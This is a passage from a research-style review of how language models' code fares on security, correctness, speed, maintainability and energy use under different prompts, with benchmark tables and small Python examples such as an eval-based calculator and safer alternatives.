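Kabanov concluded that a lack of security knowledge was not the models' main problem. They could often identify the right defence when asked directly. In several cases that Kabanov audited, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes but then wrote a vulnerable program.

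Models may write vulnerable code partly because the existing code is insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents completed code critical to memory safety in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code was insecure than when it was secure, and the average gap reached 35.4%. The effect was much smaller on 96 tasks that required adding a new back-end application to a repository with others. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure programs fell by 3.4% on average.

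The agents recognised the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9% of cases, and in 76.5% they explained their choice by citing other code they had followed. A model's explanation of its choices is weak evidence of what caused them, but the comparison between secure and insecure surrounding code doesn't rely on those explanations. The security of generated code therefore depends partly on the project, and a benchmark that starts from an empty folder won't measure this effect.

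### The plainest request

Veracode, another security vendor, regularly gives models ordinary programming tasks with no security instruction at all. Its October 2026 edition covered 18 models and four languages. As Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, explains, Veracode looks for four kinds of flaw:

- SQL injection, as in the email function at the start of this report
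- weak cryptography
- cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script ends up in a page that other people open
- log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's log

Veracode (2026) found that models wrote code without a security flaw for 62% of tasks on average. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, reached 73%. The average had been 56% in July, which *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) described as a year-long standstill. These rates measure only security, so they can't be compared with the joint rates above.

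The average combines very different results for different flaws. Models avoided SQL injection in 83.7% of cases and weak cryptography in 87.4%, both almost unchanged since July. They avoided cross-site scripting in 18% of cases, up from 15%. Those three rates changed so little that most of the overall gain must come from log injection. Vonk points out that Veracode's announcement doesn't give the number of tasks per flaw, so it is hard to know how meaningful a shift of a few points is.

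### Speed and maintainability by default

The baseline figures for speed and maintainability are mostly older. Kadam cites a test in which GPT-4's programs took, on average, 3.12 times as long to run as the human-written reference solutions. In a later benchmark covering six languages, models' code was also slower than human experts' code, with larger gaps in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript. Efficiency benchmarks typically use fast solutions as their reference, so the comparison is with good programmers.

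An early study of ChatGPT found style or maintainability issues in 1,930 of 4,066 solutions. More recently, researchers had agents repeatedly extend their own programs and compared the results with 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and scored twice as high on a measure of structural decay. Both problems grew in most runs, so testing only the first version of a program will understate them.

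Kadam notes that several benchmarks measure quality only when the prompt requests it. These benchmarks test whether a model follows that instruction, but the model may write differently by default. Counting them as evidence on default maintainability would overstate how much evidence there is.

### Why the correlations disagree

These averages don't show whether models that are more often correct also write better code in other ways. Kadam's comparison of thirteen models found that correctness was strongly correlated with maintainability and security, but hardly at all with efficiency. With so few models, the efficiency correlation of 0.22 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.7, so there could be a moderate correlation in either direction.

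*Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) appears to contradict the first two results. It tested C# code that four models each wrote for 85 short tasks from HumanEval, which makes 340 pairs of model and task. The correlation between correctness and a combined quality score was 0.075, not significantly different from zero. The paper concludes that a model's pass rate is no guide to the quality of its code.

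The correlation between passing a task and code quality can be close to zero across individual programs even when the correlation between pass rate and average quality is perfect across models. Suppose four models pass 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of their tasks, and their programs average 70, 72, 74 and 76 points for quality. Across the models, the correlation is exactly 1. But individual programs vary much more than the averages do. If each model's programs have a standard deviation of 15 points, and its working and failing programs have the same average quality, the correlation across individual programs is about 0.02.

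A figure of 0.075 means that a developer can infer almost nothing about how well structured a particular program is from whether it passed its tests.

*Benchmarking the Titans* also ranks its four models by correctness and by quality, and the two rankings differ. Four models are too few to show much, since two unrelated rankings of four would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. The same caution applies to the four models in *PreMaQ*.

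Kadam measures correctness and most other qualities on different tasks, so the strong correlations mean that models that do well at contests also tend to write cleaner code elsewhere. General ability could explain both. When researchers measure two qualities on the same tasks, task difficulty can also link them. On SusVibes tasks that required changes to one file, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent produced working solutions 66.9% of the time and solutions that both worked and were secure 15.4% of the time. On tasks that involved more than two files, these rates fell to 30.3% and 3.0%. The secure share of its working solutions fell from 23% to 10%, although the 10% figure rests on a single secure solution.

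A weak model that solves only easy tasks can therefore look more secure than it is. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues compared models only on tasks that all four had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest pass rates, ranked as the most secure, at 30.4% compared with 18.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. But it solved at most 37 tasks with any one agent program, so the difference is only a few solutions.

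Whether more capable agents write safer code can depend on how security is measured, even with the same models and tasks. Endor Labs' June 2026 leaderboard lists 21 pairs of agent program and model. Across them, the pass rate correlates at 0.68 with the joint rate (the share of programs that both work and are secure) but at −0.09 with conditional security (the share of working programs that are secure). Adding the five pairs that Haynes lists changes these correlations to 0.64 and 0.17. Some of the correlation with the joint rate is arithmetic, because the joint rate can never exceed the pass rate. Conditional security has no such limit, and by that measure the more capable agents were hardly safer. Similarly, in one of Kabanov's tests, the model with the highest rate of correct code ranked last for security.

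Counts of maintainability issues depend just as much on the measure used. Kadam's strong correlations are with issues per thousand lines. In Sonar's comparison, the most accurate model did well on that measure but not on issues per passing task.

### A gap is not yet a trade-off

The large gap between working code and secure code doesn't by itself show that one quality comes at the expense of the other. In Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each solved 84.9% of the tasks, but GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many securely. Much better security was therefore possible at Opus 4.6's level of correctness.

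The agent program also affects the results. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 62.6% in Codex and 84.9% in Cursor, but its joint rate, the share of tasks with code that was both correct and secure, was nearly the same, at 22.4% and 24.0%. Almost all of the additional working solutions in Cursor were vulnerable, so a developer who accepted everything that passed the functional tests would have accepted vulnerable code on 61% of tasks in Cursor, compared with 40% in Codex. Better functional performance can therefore increase a user's exposure to vulnerable code even when no secure program has become insecure.

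Kabanov's study also suggests that the models could do better. When they had to write down the likely threats before coding and then review the result for security, the joint rate rose to between 47% and 56%. This took four to five times as much computing as generating the code alone.

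## Asking for secure code

A request for secure code can range from a clearer description of the task to a set of attacks the program must withstand. In most experiments, such requests raise the joint rate, but many also lower the pass rate by a few percentage points. The example of a small calculator shows what can cause that loss and how a program can avoid it.

### A calculator written three ways

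For BaxBench's calculator task, Vero and colleagues print the solution that Qwen2.5 72B, an open model, wrote from the plain prompt. Its core takes the insecure shortcut from the previous section, using Python's `eval` to run the visitor's text as code:

```python
def calculate(text):
    return str(eval(text))
```

The input `1 + 2*3` gives 7, and the functional tests pass. But the benchmark's exploit sends a line that starts another program on the server to check which account is in use. The result was "root", the account with full control of the system.

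Now suppose that the specification calls for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and parentheses, and that a model with a security reminder in its prompt adds a filter:

```python
import re

def calculate(text):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9+*. -]+", text):
        raise ValueError("invalid input")
    return str(eval(text))
```

The filter stops the exploit by rejecting letters, but it also rejects the slash and parentheses, so `6/4` produces an error and the program fails its functional tests. The filter still allows dangerous input such as `9**9**9`. In Python, `**` means "to the power of", so the result has about 370 million digits, and computing it would tie up the server. BaxBench also checks its calculators for this kind of overload.

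A third version works out the structure of the sum before calculating anything:

```python
import ast, operator

OPS = {ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
       ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv}

def calculate(text):
    def value(node):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
            return node.value
        if isinstance(node, ast.UnaryOp) and isinstance(node.op, ast.USub):
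            return -value(node.operand)
        if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
            return OPS[type(node.op)](value(node.left), value(node.right))
        raise ValueError("invalid input")
    return str(value(ast.parse(text.strip(), mode="eval").body))
```

Here `ast.parse` turns the text into a tree of operations without running it, and the function calculates only the operations it supports. Division and parentheses work, but the exploit fails because it is a function call, and `9**9**9` fails because it uses powers. A public service should also limit the length of the input. Qwen2.5 72B wrote a parser of this kind when the prompt included security advice.

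A reminder can therefore make the code less correct when the model adds a check stricter than the specification. The parser takes more code, but it meets the specification and resists both attacks, so the loss of correctness was avoidable.

The calculators that models wrote for BaxBench were safer when the prompts were more specific about security. Across all the models, the code injection attack worked on 46% of the calculators that passed the functional tests with the plain prompt. That fell to 23% with a general security reminder and to 4% when the prompt named the weaknesses to avoid. For the overload attack, the figures were 57%, 34% and 13%. These percentages leave out calculators that failed the functional tests, so they do not measure how many the reminders broke.

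### Describing the task clearly

The mildest option is to make the task clearer without mentioning security. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, wrote 165 small Python tasks prone to known weaknesses and described each one in four ways. The most precise version reads like an expert engineer's specification. The next leaves some edge cases unspecified, the third omits details such as data types and error handling, and the last reads like a novice's request and sometimes contradicts itself. All four versions are about the same length.

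Ten models wrote the programs. An automated review, guided by experts' checklists, checked the working programs for vulnerabilities. The table gives the percentage of working programs with a vulnerability for four of the eight groups of weaknesses. The last row is the unweighted average of all eight.

| Type of weakness | Precise | Slightly incomplete | Vague | Vague and contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
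| Access control | 13.6 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 49.8 |
| Handling of errors and exceptional conditions | 23.1 | 26.9 | 32.7 | 58.6 |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| Injection | 31.3 | 32.6 | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| Average of all eight groups | 18.6 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 33.8 |

Correctness fell as well, according to a majority vote of three language models. Wang and colleagues don't report the share of programs that both worked and were secure, but it must have fallen too, because the pass rate and the secure share of working programs both fell on average.

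Wang and colleagues suggest that a model fills gaps in a request with whatever is simplest to write, which is often insecure. A more precise request leaves fewer gaps, but they suggest it doesn't help against injection, because the most direct way to follow even a clear instruction is to paste the user's text into a command.

Ordinary vagueness has a smaller effect than the last column suggests. The average rises by only 4.4 points between the precise and the vague descriptions, and most of the rise comes at the final step, where the requests also contradict themselves. Precise specifications also tend to cover how to handle unusual input, which overlaps with what the reviewers count as proper error handling. Language models judged both qualities, and they can be poor at telling safe code from vulnerable code.

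BaxBench tests security with real attacks. As the previous section described, replacing a plain-text description with a formal specification raised both the pass rate and the joint rate for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also raised them for OpenAI's o3-mini, by 7.9 and 3.0 points respectively, so about three in five of the additional working programs were insecure. A clearer description doesn't force a choice between correctness and security, but it helps correctness more.

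### A general reminder

A generic reminder asks for secure code without naming a specific weakness. Peng and colleagues added one to the prompts of their benchmark, CWEval: "Your code should be secure and should NOT contain any vulnerability". They drew 100 programs for each of 119 short tasks from four 2024 models. The percentages below are for a single draw, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

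| Model | Working, before | after | Working and secure, before | after | Working but insecure, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 75.2 | 44.5 | 48.2 | 30.9 | 27.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.8 | 71.6 | 43.2 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7 | 68.2 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.8 | 65.8 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 28.9 |

The pass rate fell for every model, though by only 0.2 points for GPT-4o mini. The joint rate rose for three models and fell for Llama, which produced fewer working programs, both secure and insecure. The benchmark has only 119 tasks, so changes of this size may partly reflect which tasks it includes. Still, all four models produced fewer programs that worked but were insecure, which are the ones people are most likely to use without noticing the flaw.

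With 50 draws per task, Llama's chance of producing at least one working program was 92.1% without the reminder and 92.4% with it. Its chance of producing at least one that was both working and secure rose from 61.8% to 65.9%. Llama could still solve the tasks with the reminder, but a smaller share of its attempts succeeded. The loss of correctness also disappeared at 50 draws for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Gemini 1.5 Flash still lost 1.8 points.

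BaxBench's generic reminder is similar: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." Vero and colleagues found that it considerably improved the joint rates of three reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The other models they compared did not improve significantly.

The difference is visible in cross-site scripting. The table shows how many programs this attack succeeded on, as a percentage of the working programs where it was possible. The last column is for a prompt that names the weaknesses.

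| Model | Plain prompt | Generic reminder | Weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 96 | 63 | 5 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 74 | 42 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 83 | 33 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 45 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 90 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84 | 86 | 73 |

A reasoning model may use its extra text to work out what "best practices" means for the task. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing from the generic reminder but did better once the prompt specified what to look for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, since it improved with the generic reminder although it was not running as a reasoning model. The ability to turn general advice into a specific defence may therefore matter more than whether a model is labelled a reasoning model.

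A reminder can also make results worse. Liang and colleagues tried one on nine CWEval tasks, with five attempts at each. The joint rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B rose from 28.9% to 44.4%, but that of Qwen3-32B fell from 22.2% to 11.1%. The fall is weak evidence about the model in general because it amounts to five of 45 attempts, and a single task could account for all five.

### Newer models and longer programs

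In the most recent test of a security prompt, correctness hardly fell. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 185 Python tasks, once with a standard prompt and once with a security-focused one. The security prompt described the model as security-conscious and gave more concrete advice than the usual reminder. For example, it told the model to validate all inputs, avoid `eval` and handle errors without revealing internal details.

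No model's correctness changed significantly. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 98.9% to 97.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 98.9% to 98.4%, and GPT-4o from 87.0% to 89.7%, the largest change of any model. However, the set-up gave correctness some protection, because every prompt included examples of the functional tests and a model whose first program failed the public tests got one chance to repair it. If the security prompt led a model to write an overly strict filter, those tests could have exposed the mistake.

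In an earlier version of the same experiment, the security prompt appeared to substantially reduce the share of tasks Gemini 2.5 Flash solved, because it made the answers longer and a 1,024-token limit cut some of them off. With the security prompt, the model solved 83.8% of the tasks under that limit and 91.4% after the researchers raised it to 16,384 tokens. The standard prompt also gives 91.4% in the final results.

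Every model wrote longer programs when asked for secure code. On the 120 tasks that all the models solved with both prompts, Claude Sonnet 5's programs grew from an average of 18.0 logical lines to 35.9, and GPT-4o's from 16.4 to 18.9. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a piece of code, rose from 5.2 to 7.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4.8 to 5.8 for GPT-4o. Longer code with more branches usually takes more effort to read and change, so the prompt may have made the programs somewhat harder to maintain.

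It is unclear whether the extra code improved security. Siddeeq and colleagues checked the programs with two static analysers but did not test them with attacks. Warnings from one analyser, Bandit, fell from 24 to 15 for GPT-4o across all 185 tasks, while low-severity warnings for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0 to 20. The additional branches may be the checks that the prompt requested, or they may guard against risks that the tasks don't pose. In BaxBench, secure programs were only 5.9% longer than insecure ones, while in Siddeeq and colleagues' study the average length rose by 15% to 99%, depending on the model. The tasks and units differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the extra code was unnecessary.

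### Letting the model name the risks

A user can ask the model to identify likely weaknesses before it writes the program, instead of relying on a general request. Zhao and colleagues tested this on SusVibes. They gave the agent a list of all the weakness types in the benchmark, with descriptions. The agent chose the ones relevant to its task, then wrote the code taking those into account. In a separate test, they used an oracle reminder, a prompt that named the actual weakness.

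Both tests used SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. The baseline is that pair's earlier result, with the light reminder in the agent's usual instructions.

| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Secure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% | 21% |
| Agent names the risks first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 40.3% | 27% |

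The paper's introduction gives a seven-point loss in functional correctness for these strategies together, but in the results that loss comes from letting the agent choose the risks. On the 186 tasks, this led to 13 fewer working solutions, though five more that both worked and were secure. Naming the right risk lowered correctness by 1.6 points, or three tasks, and led to six more solutions that both worked and were secure. Only the loss of 13 is large enough to suggest a real effect, and it comes from one model in one agent program.

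The weaknesses the agent chose to guard against help explain the difference. It listed an average of 7.2 weakness types per task, while the tests targeted about 1.1, so roughly nine in ten of the risks it prepared for were irrelevant to the tests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected functional requirements or edge cases. Each unnecessary defence is another chance to write something like the calculator's filter. Insecure solutions often became secure under this prompt, but some that had been both correct and secure stopped working.

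In many of the working but insecure solutions, the agent had identified the right risk and still written vulnerable code, as models in Kabanov's study also did. When its solution was working and secure, its list of risks had included about 67% of the weaknesses that the tests targeted. When the solution was working but insecure, the list had still included 56% of them.

Among the tasks the agent solved under all three prompts, its solutions were slightly more often secure when it had listed the risks itself than when the prompt supplied the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that choosing the risks may help the agent understand how they apply to the project. If so, a shorter list might keep most of the benefit and break less code, but they did not test that.

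Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, found no overall gain from a related method. Their prompt listed weakness types from the CWE catalogue that matched the task and asked the model to reason about them before writing the code. They tested this method and three simpler ones on 200 tasks in Python, Java, C and C++, using five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Neither the share of vulnerable programs nor the number of vulnerabilities relative to code size fell significantly. The mix of weaknesses changed, in ways that depended on the programming language. The evaluation did not cover whether the programs worked, so it gives no rate for programs that were both correct and secure.

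Wang and colleagues also found that prompting affected some weaknesses differently from others. They used a chain of prompts that led the model through the task step by step and asked about possible protections. With precise task descriptions, the share of working programs with an injection flaw fell from 31.3% to 18.6%, but problems with error handling rose from 23.1% to 27.5%.

### Naming the right weakness

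An oracle reminder tells the model which weaknesses to avoid. BaxBench's version repeats the generic sentence, then lists every weakness known to be a risk for the task, 3.3 on average, each with its description from the CWE catalogue. It gave the highest joint rate on every model for which Vero and colleagues compared the three prompts, but it also generally reduced the number of programs that passed the functional tests.

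The benefit varied greatly from one application to another. These are the percentages of working programs on which an attack succeeded:

| Application and weakness | Plain prompt | Generic reminder | Weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki, cross-site scripting | 82 | 45 | 10 |
| Song downloads, access to files outside the permitted folder | 73 | 53 | 8 |
| Logging service, forged log entries | 100 | 96 | 32 |
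| Text extraction from zip files, overload | 83 | 81 | 78 |
| Storage for secrets, poorly protected credentials | 100 | 98 | 100 |

In the first three applications, the models could often write the defence but left it out until prompted. In the last two, naming the problem hardly helped. The prompt named each weakness and described it in general terms, but didn't explain how to avoid it in that particular application. A warning about overload, for example, doesn't specify how large an archive the service should accept or when to stop unpacking it. A more exact instruction might have worked better.

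Vero and colleagues use the oracle reminder to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve. They reasonably call it unrealistic, because a developer would have to foresee every weakness, but some weaknesses are easy to predict from the task. A developer who asks for a page that displays visitors' comments can name cross-site scripting, and one who asks for file downloads can require that nobody reach files outside a given folder. BaxBench does not test such prompts, which are more specific than the generic reminder but less complete than the oracle.

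### Putting security tests in the prompt

The most specific request includes the tests. For the calculator, one test could check that `6/4` returns 1.5, and another could check that the exploit produces an error. Together, they give the model the information to rule out both the overly strict filter and `eval`.

Liang and colleagues compared prompts with and without such tests on 31 tasks from three benchmarks: CWEval, SALLM and CodeGuard+. The model saw only the visible tests, and the hidden ones served for the final evaluation. Every comparison below is for a single attempt, without any chance to repair the program. Six of the nine combinations of benchmark and model gave these joint rates on the hidden tests:

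| Tasks | Model | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Qwen3-32B | 22.2% | 73.3% |
| SALLM | Qwen3.6-27B | 60.0% | 90.9% |
| SALLM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.7% | 81.8% |
| SALLM | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| CodeGuard+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| CodeGuard+ | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.1% | 81.8% |

The other three combinations also improved, and the average gain across all nine was 19.3 points. For Qwen3-32B, a general reminder halved the joint rate on the same nine tasks, while the tests more than tripled it.

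Correctness often rose too. On the CodeGuard+ tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's pass rate rose from 80.0% to 89.1%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 92.7% to 90.9%. Part of the benefit came from the functional tests. In the CWEval experiments, showing the models only the functional tests improved the joint rate of all three, and adding the security tests improved it further. Unlike a general reminder, the full set of tests specifies both the behavior the code must preserve and the vulnerabilities it must avoid.

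The two declines had different causes. With tests in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote more programs that worked, but the share that was secure fell from 74.5% to 56.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had little room to improve, and some of its new programs passed every test in the prompt but failed hidden ones. One program withstood all the visible attacks on its database, but hidden tests showed that it did not protect the data. Liang and colleagues point out that tests can lead a model to fit its code to particular values and follow the written requirements less closely.

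Out of 465 attempts, 389 programs passed all the visible tests when the prompt included them, compared with 213 when it did not. Of the 389, 73 (19%) failed the hidden tests, compared with 12 of the 213 (6%). Including the tests in the prompt produced many more good programs, but it made passing those tests a less reliable sign of quality. A developer who uses this method should therefore keep some tests out of the prompt.

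The evidence for the average gain is also limited. With only 31 tasks, all of them Python functions or small components, none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Writing the tests also takes more knowledge than adding a sentence to the prompt, because a developer who doesn't know that `9**9**9` can stall a server won't write a test for it.

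### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about whether asking for secure code helps comes from how researchers measured security. Siddeeq and colleagues used static analysers, Kharma and colleagues added a manual review, and neither group found a consistent improvement. Most studies that ran attacks or security tests did find some. In CodeAssay, the analysers had little to detect. Across the 120 tasks that every model solved, each combination of model and prompt produced between 8 and 21 Bandit warnings, compared with 12 for the human-written solutions. When the plain prompt leads to so few detectable faults, a measurable reduction would be hard to achieve even with a very good security reminder.

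Analysers can also make a technique look better than it is. When Kadam compared published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, the security techniques reduced warnings from rule-based detectors far more often than they raised the joint rate. Many studies can't be checked for this problem because they did not measure correctness. This was true of 34 of the 113 prompting studies in Kadam's review, which covers maintainability and speed as well as security.

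The effect of a reminder also depends on the model. The same generic sentence in BaxBench helped o1 but did little for GPT-4o, so an average over many models can hide a useful effect on some of them. The CWEval experiment used no reasoning models, and Liang and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of the newer models in their study. Neither study can show how well a reminder works when a model reasons before answering.

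The measured losses do not clearly grow with the size of the task, although larger tasks give a model more to break. They ranged from 0.2 to 6.1 points for CWEval's short functions and from 1.6 to 7.0 points for SusVibes, where a task has 67 functional tests on average and a single misplaced defence can fail one of them. The rest of the prompt may matter as much as task size. CodeAssay's models could see functional tests and repair a failure, and they lost almost nothing. The SusVibes agent could run its own code, but it did not have the hidden tests and had to guess which risks were relevant.

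The strongest evidence on security reminders comes from studies that ran real attacks on code for the same tasks, written with and without a reminder, mainly by models released in 2024 and early 2025. Newer agents may respond better, but a reminder doesn't solve the problem for them, since every agent in Endor Labs' tests already had one.

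## Asking for faster code

Asking for secure code usually adds work to a program, such as checking the input, but asking for faster code means asking the model to leave work out. The program stays correct only if that work was unnecessary. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, many of the programs that models tried to speed up stopped working. With current models, the speed gains from prompting are often small and depend on the model, the programming language and how researchers measure speed.

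### How a program gets faster

The largest gains come from a better algorithm. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) opens with a C++ program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. A loop needs N additions, while the formula N × (N + 1) ÷ 2 takes the same short time for any N.

Even this change carries a risk. If both versions use ordinary 32-bit integers, which have a maximum of 2,147,483,647, the product N × (N + 1) becomes too large at N = 46,341. The slower loop gives the right answer up to N = 65,535, so the faster version introduces errors for values from 46,341 to 65,535. A wider integer type fixes this with almost no effect on performance.

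Other algorithms rely on a property of the input. Binary search finds an item by repeatedly halving a sorted list, and can miss the item if the list is unsorted. If the item occurs several times, binary search may also return a different position from a search that starts at the front.

A better data structure can save just as much. This function checks whether a list contains any duplicates by comparing every pair:

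```python
from itertools import combinations

def has_duplicate(items):
    return any(a == b for a, b in combinations(items, 2))
```

For 10,000 different items, it makes 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 comparisons, or about 50 million. A version that remembers what it has seen in a set needs only 10,000 look-ups:

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    seen = set()
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
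            return True
        seen.add(item)
    return False
```

A set is fast because it stores each item at a position determined by a number, called a hash, that it computes from the item. Python doesn't allow lists to be hashed, because their contents could change later. Given `[[1, 2], [1, 2]]`, the first function returns `True` and the second stops with an error. Tests that use only numbers and words won't trigger this error, and five items are too few to show the gain in speed.

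The obvious repairs also fail on some inputs. Converting each inner list to a tuple, a fixed sequence that Python can hash, makes `[1, 2]` and `(1, 2)` count as duplicates, although the first function treats them as different. Sorting the items and comparing neighbours takes about 130,000 comparisons and handles nested lists, but it fails on a list that mixes numbers and words. A developer who knows the items will always be numbers can say so in the prompt, and the model can then safely use a set.

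The smallest gains usually come from doing the same thing in fewer operations, for example by moving a repeated calculation out of a loop. But a step that looks redundant may be necessary. A function that changes a list may need to copy it first so that the caller's data stays the same. Django runs a dummy password check to hide which usernames exist, and removing it would make the program faster but less secure.

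### Rewriting slow programs

Shypula and colleagues gave models 978 slow C++ programs from programming contests and asked for faster versions. They measured speed in a processor simulator because ordinary timing was too noisy. With ordinary timing, 500 programs showed an average "speed-up" of 1.12 times over identical copies of themselves.

The table shows GPT-4's results with one attempt per program. A rewrite that was broken or slower counts as a speed-up of 1.0, since the user can keep the original.

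| Prompt | At least 10% faster and correct | Average speed-up | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to improve performance | 8.5% | 1.15 | 93.3% |
| Two fixed examples | 18.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| Examples with step-by-step reasoning | 27.0% | 1.32 | 63.1% |
| Four retrieved examples | 51.0% | 2.53 | 79.4% |

Each example paired a slow program with a faster version. For the last row, software searched about 78,000 such pairs for the ones most similar to the program at hand. Compared with the plain instruction, these examples broke an additional 14% of the programs but made an additional 43% faster. They also did better than step-by-step reasoning in every column, so much of the correctness lost with that prompt was avoidable.

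The remaining loss matters less to a user who has tests. GPT-4 with retrieved examples produced at least one correct version of 95.7% of the programs when it made eight attempts at each and tests discarded the broken ones. A user without tests would have accepted a broken rewrite about one time in five.

Waghjale, Veerendranath and colleagues (2024), in *ECCO*, tested whether models can make code more efficient without making it less correct. GPT-4o's rewrites of Python contest programs were 1.64 times as fast on average, but only 66.6% passed all the tests. When GPT-4o criticised and revised its own rewrites, the speed-up rose to 2.72 and the share that passed fell to 47.8%. The researchers concluded that no existing method could improve efficiency without reducing correctness.

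The claim that every method loses correctness is too broad. The rewriting test starts from correct programs, so correctness can only stay the same or fall. In the other half of the benchmark, where models wrote programs from a description, GPT-4o was an exception. It solved 52.1% of the problems both before and after it revised its code using the results of running it. Its programs were faster than 46% of the solutions people had submitted before the revision, and faster than 53% after it. With only 48 problems, this is weak evidence of a real gain.

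*ECCO* also can't show how asking for speed affects the correctness of new code, because every prompt for new code asked for efficiency.

### Asking for speed in new code

In *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared prompts with and without a request for faster code. Their benchmark, EvalPerf, has 121 Python tasks with inputs large enough to expose slow code. It sorts known solutions to each task into levels by how many processor instructions they execute. In the version of the score that Kadam uses, a program that reaches the second-fastest of five levels gets 80 points.

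The researchers asked several open models and GPT-4 Turbo to solve each task efficiently "by writing a fast implementation". In a second version of the prompt, they also told the models to think step by step first. Neither prompt made the code consistently or noticeably more efficient, and both commonly reduced correctness.

Kadam's results suggest that this hasn't changed much with newer models. With one call per task, an instruction naming the desired quality lowered the EvalPerf score of all four main models by 0.20 to 5.69 points. The margin of error is 2.0 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, so the smallest drop could easily be chance but the largest is probably real. Kadam gives a failing program no credit, so the drop could come from slower code, more broken programs or both.

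Kadam got mixed results from having the models outline a program's structure before writing it, using four calls per task. Planning raised Gemma 4 26B's EvalPerf score from 73.4 to 79.6, but drawing four programs from the plain prompt also raised it, to 77.0, and the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. gpt-oss-120b scored 75.1 with planning, 79.4 with a single plain call and 77.6 with four plain calls.

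The largest gains usually come from comparing algorithms, which an outline of a program's structure may not do. Kadam places LLM4EFFI, a technique for generating efficient code, among those that combine self-critique with feedback from tools, so a gain from it would not show that planning alone helps.

### Asking for code that uses less energy

Energy use is closely related to speed, since a program that does less work usually uses less energy. Rekhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of prompts for efficient code in *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting*. They tried 21 prompts on a small set of Python problems, then tested the best eight on ten models and 878 problems in Python and C++. They ran each correct program 30 or 40 times in a row, read the energy counters for the processor and memory, and subtracted the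 energy the machine would have used while idle.

The table shows the change in total energy across all ten models compared with a plain prompt. Each example pair contains an efficient and an inefficient solution to the same problem.

| Addition to the prompt | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer role, told to save energy | −9% | −15% |
| Efficiency guidelines | −21% | −16% |
| Three example pairs, competitive programmer role | −11% | −16% |
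| Three example pairs, senior engineer role | −14% | −16% |
| Eleven example pairs | −22% | −9% |
| Follow-up request for a more efficient version | −14% | −17% |
| Guidelines and follow-up request | −25% | −1% |
| Three example pairs and follow-up request | −20% | −12% |

The prompt that saved the most energy in Python saved almost none in C++. The C++ totals also depend heavily on one model, IBM's Granite-4.0-H-Small, which used up to 57% less energy. The next-largest reduction was 6.4%, and for most of the other models the prompts raised or lowered energy use by only a few per cent. In Python, the best prompt for each model reduced energy use by 28% to 50% for three models and by 5% to 11% for the other seven.

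Some prompts made the code use much more energy. The follow-up request raised the energy use of gpt-oss-120b's Python code by 74%. In Python, only the four prompts with example pairs lowered energy use for all ten models, which fits the success of examples in Shypula and colleagues' experiment. But examples were not reliable in C++, where three pairs and a follow-up request raised the energy use of Claude 4.5 Haiku's code by 21%.

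Prompts saved more when there was more work to avoid. For Python, most saved about 30% on hard problems, but none saved more than 3% on easy ones.

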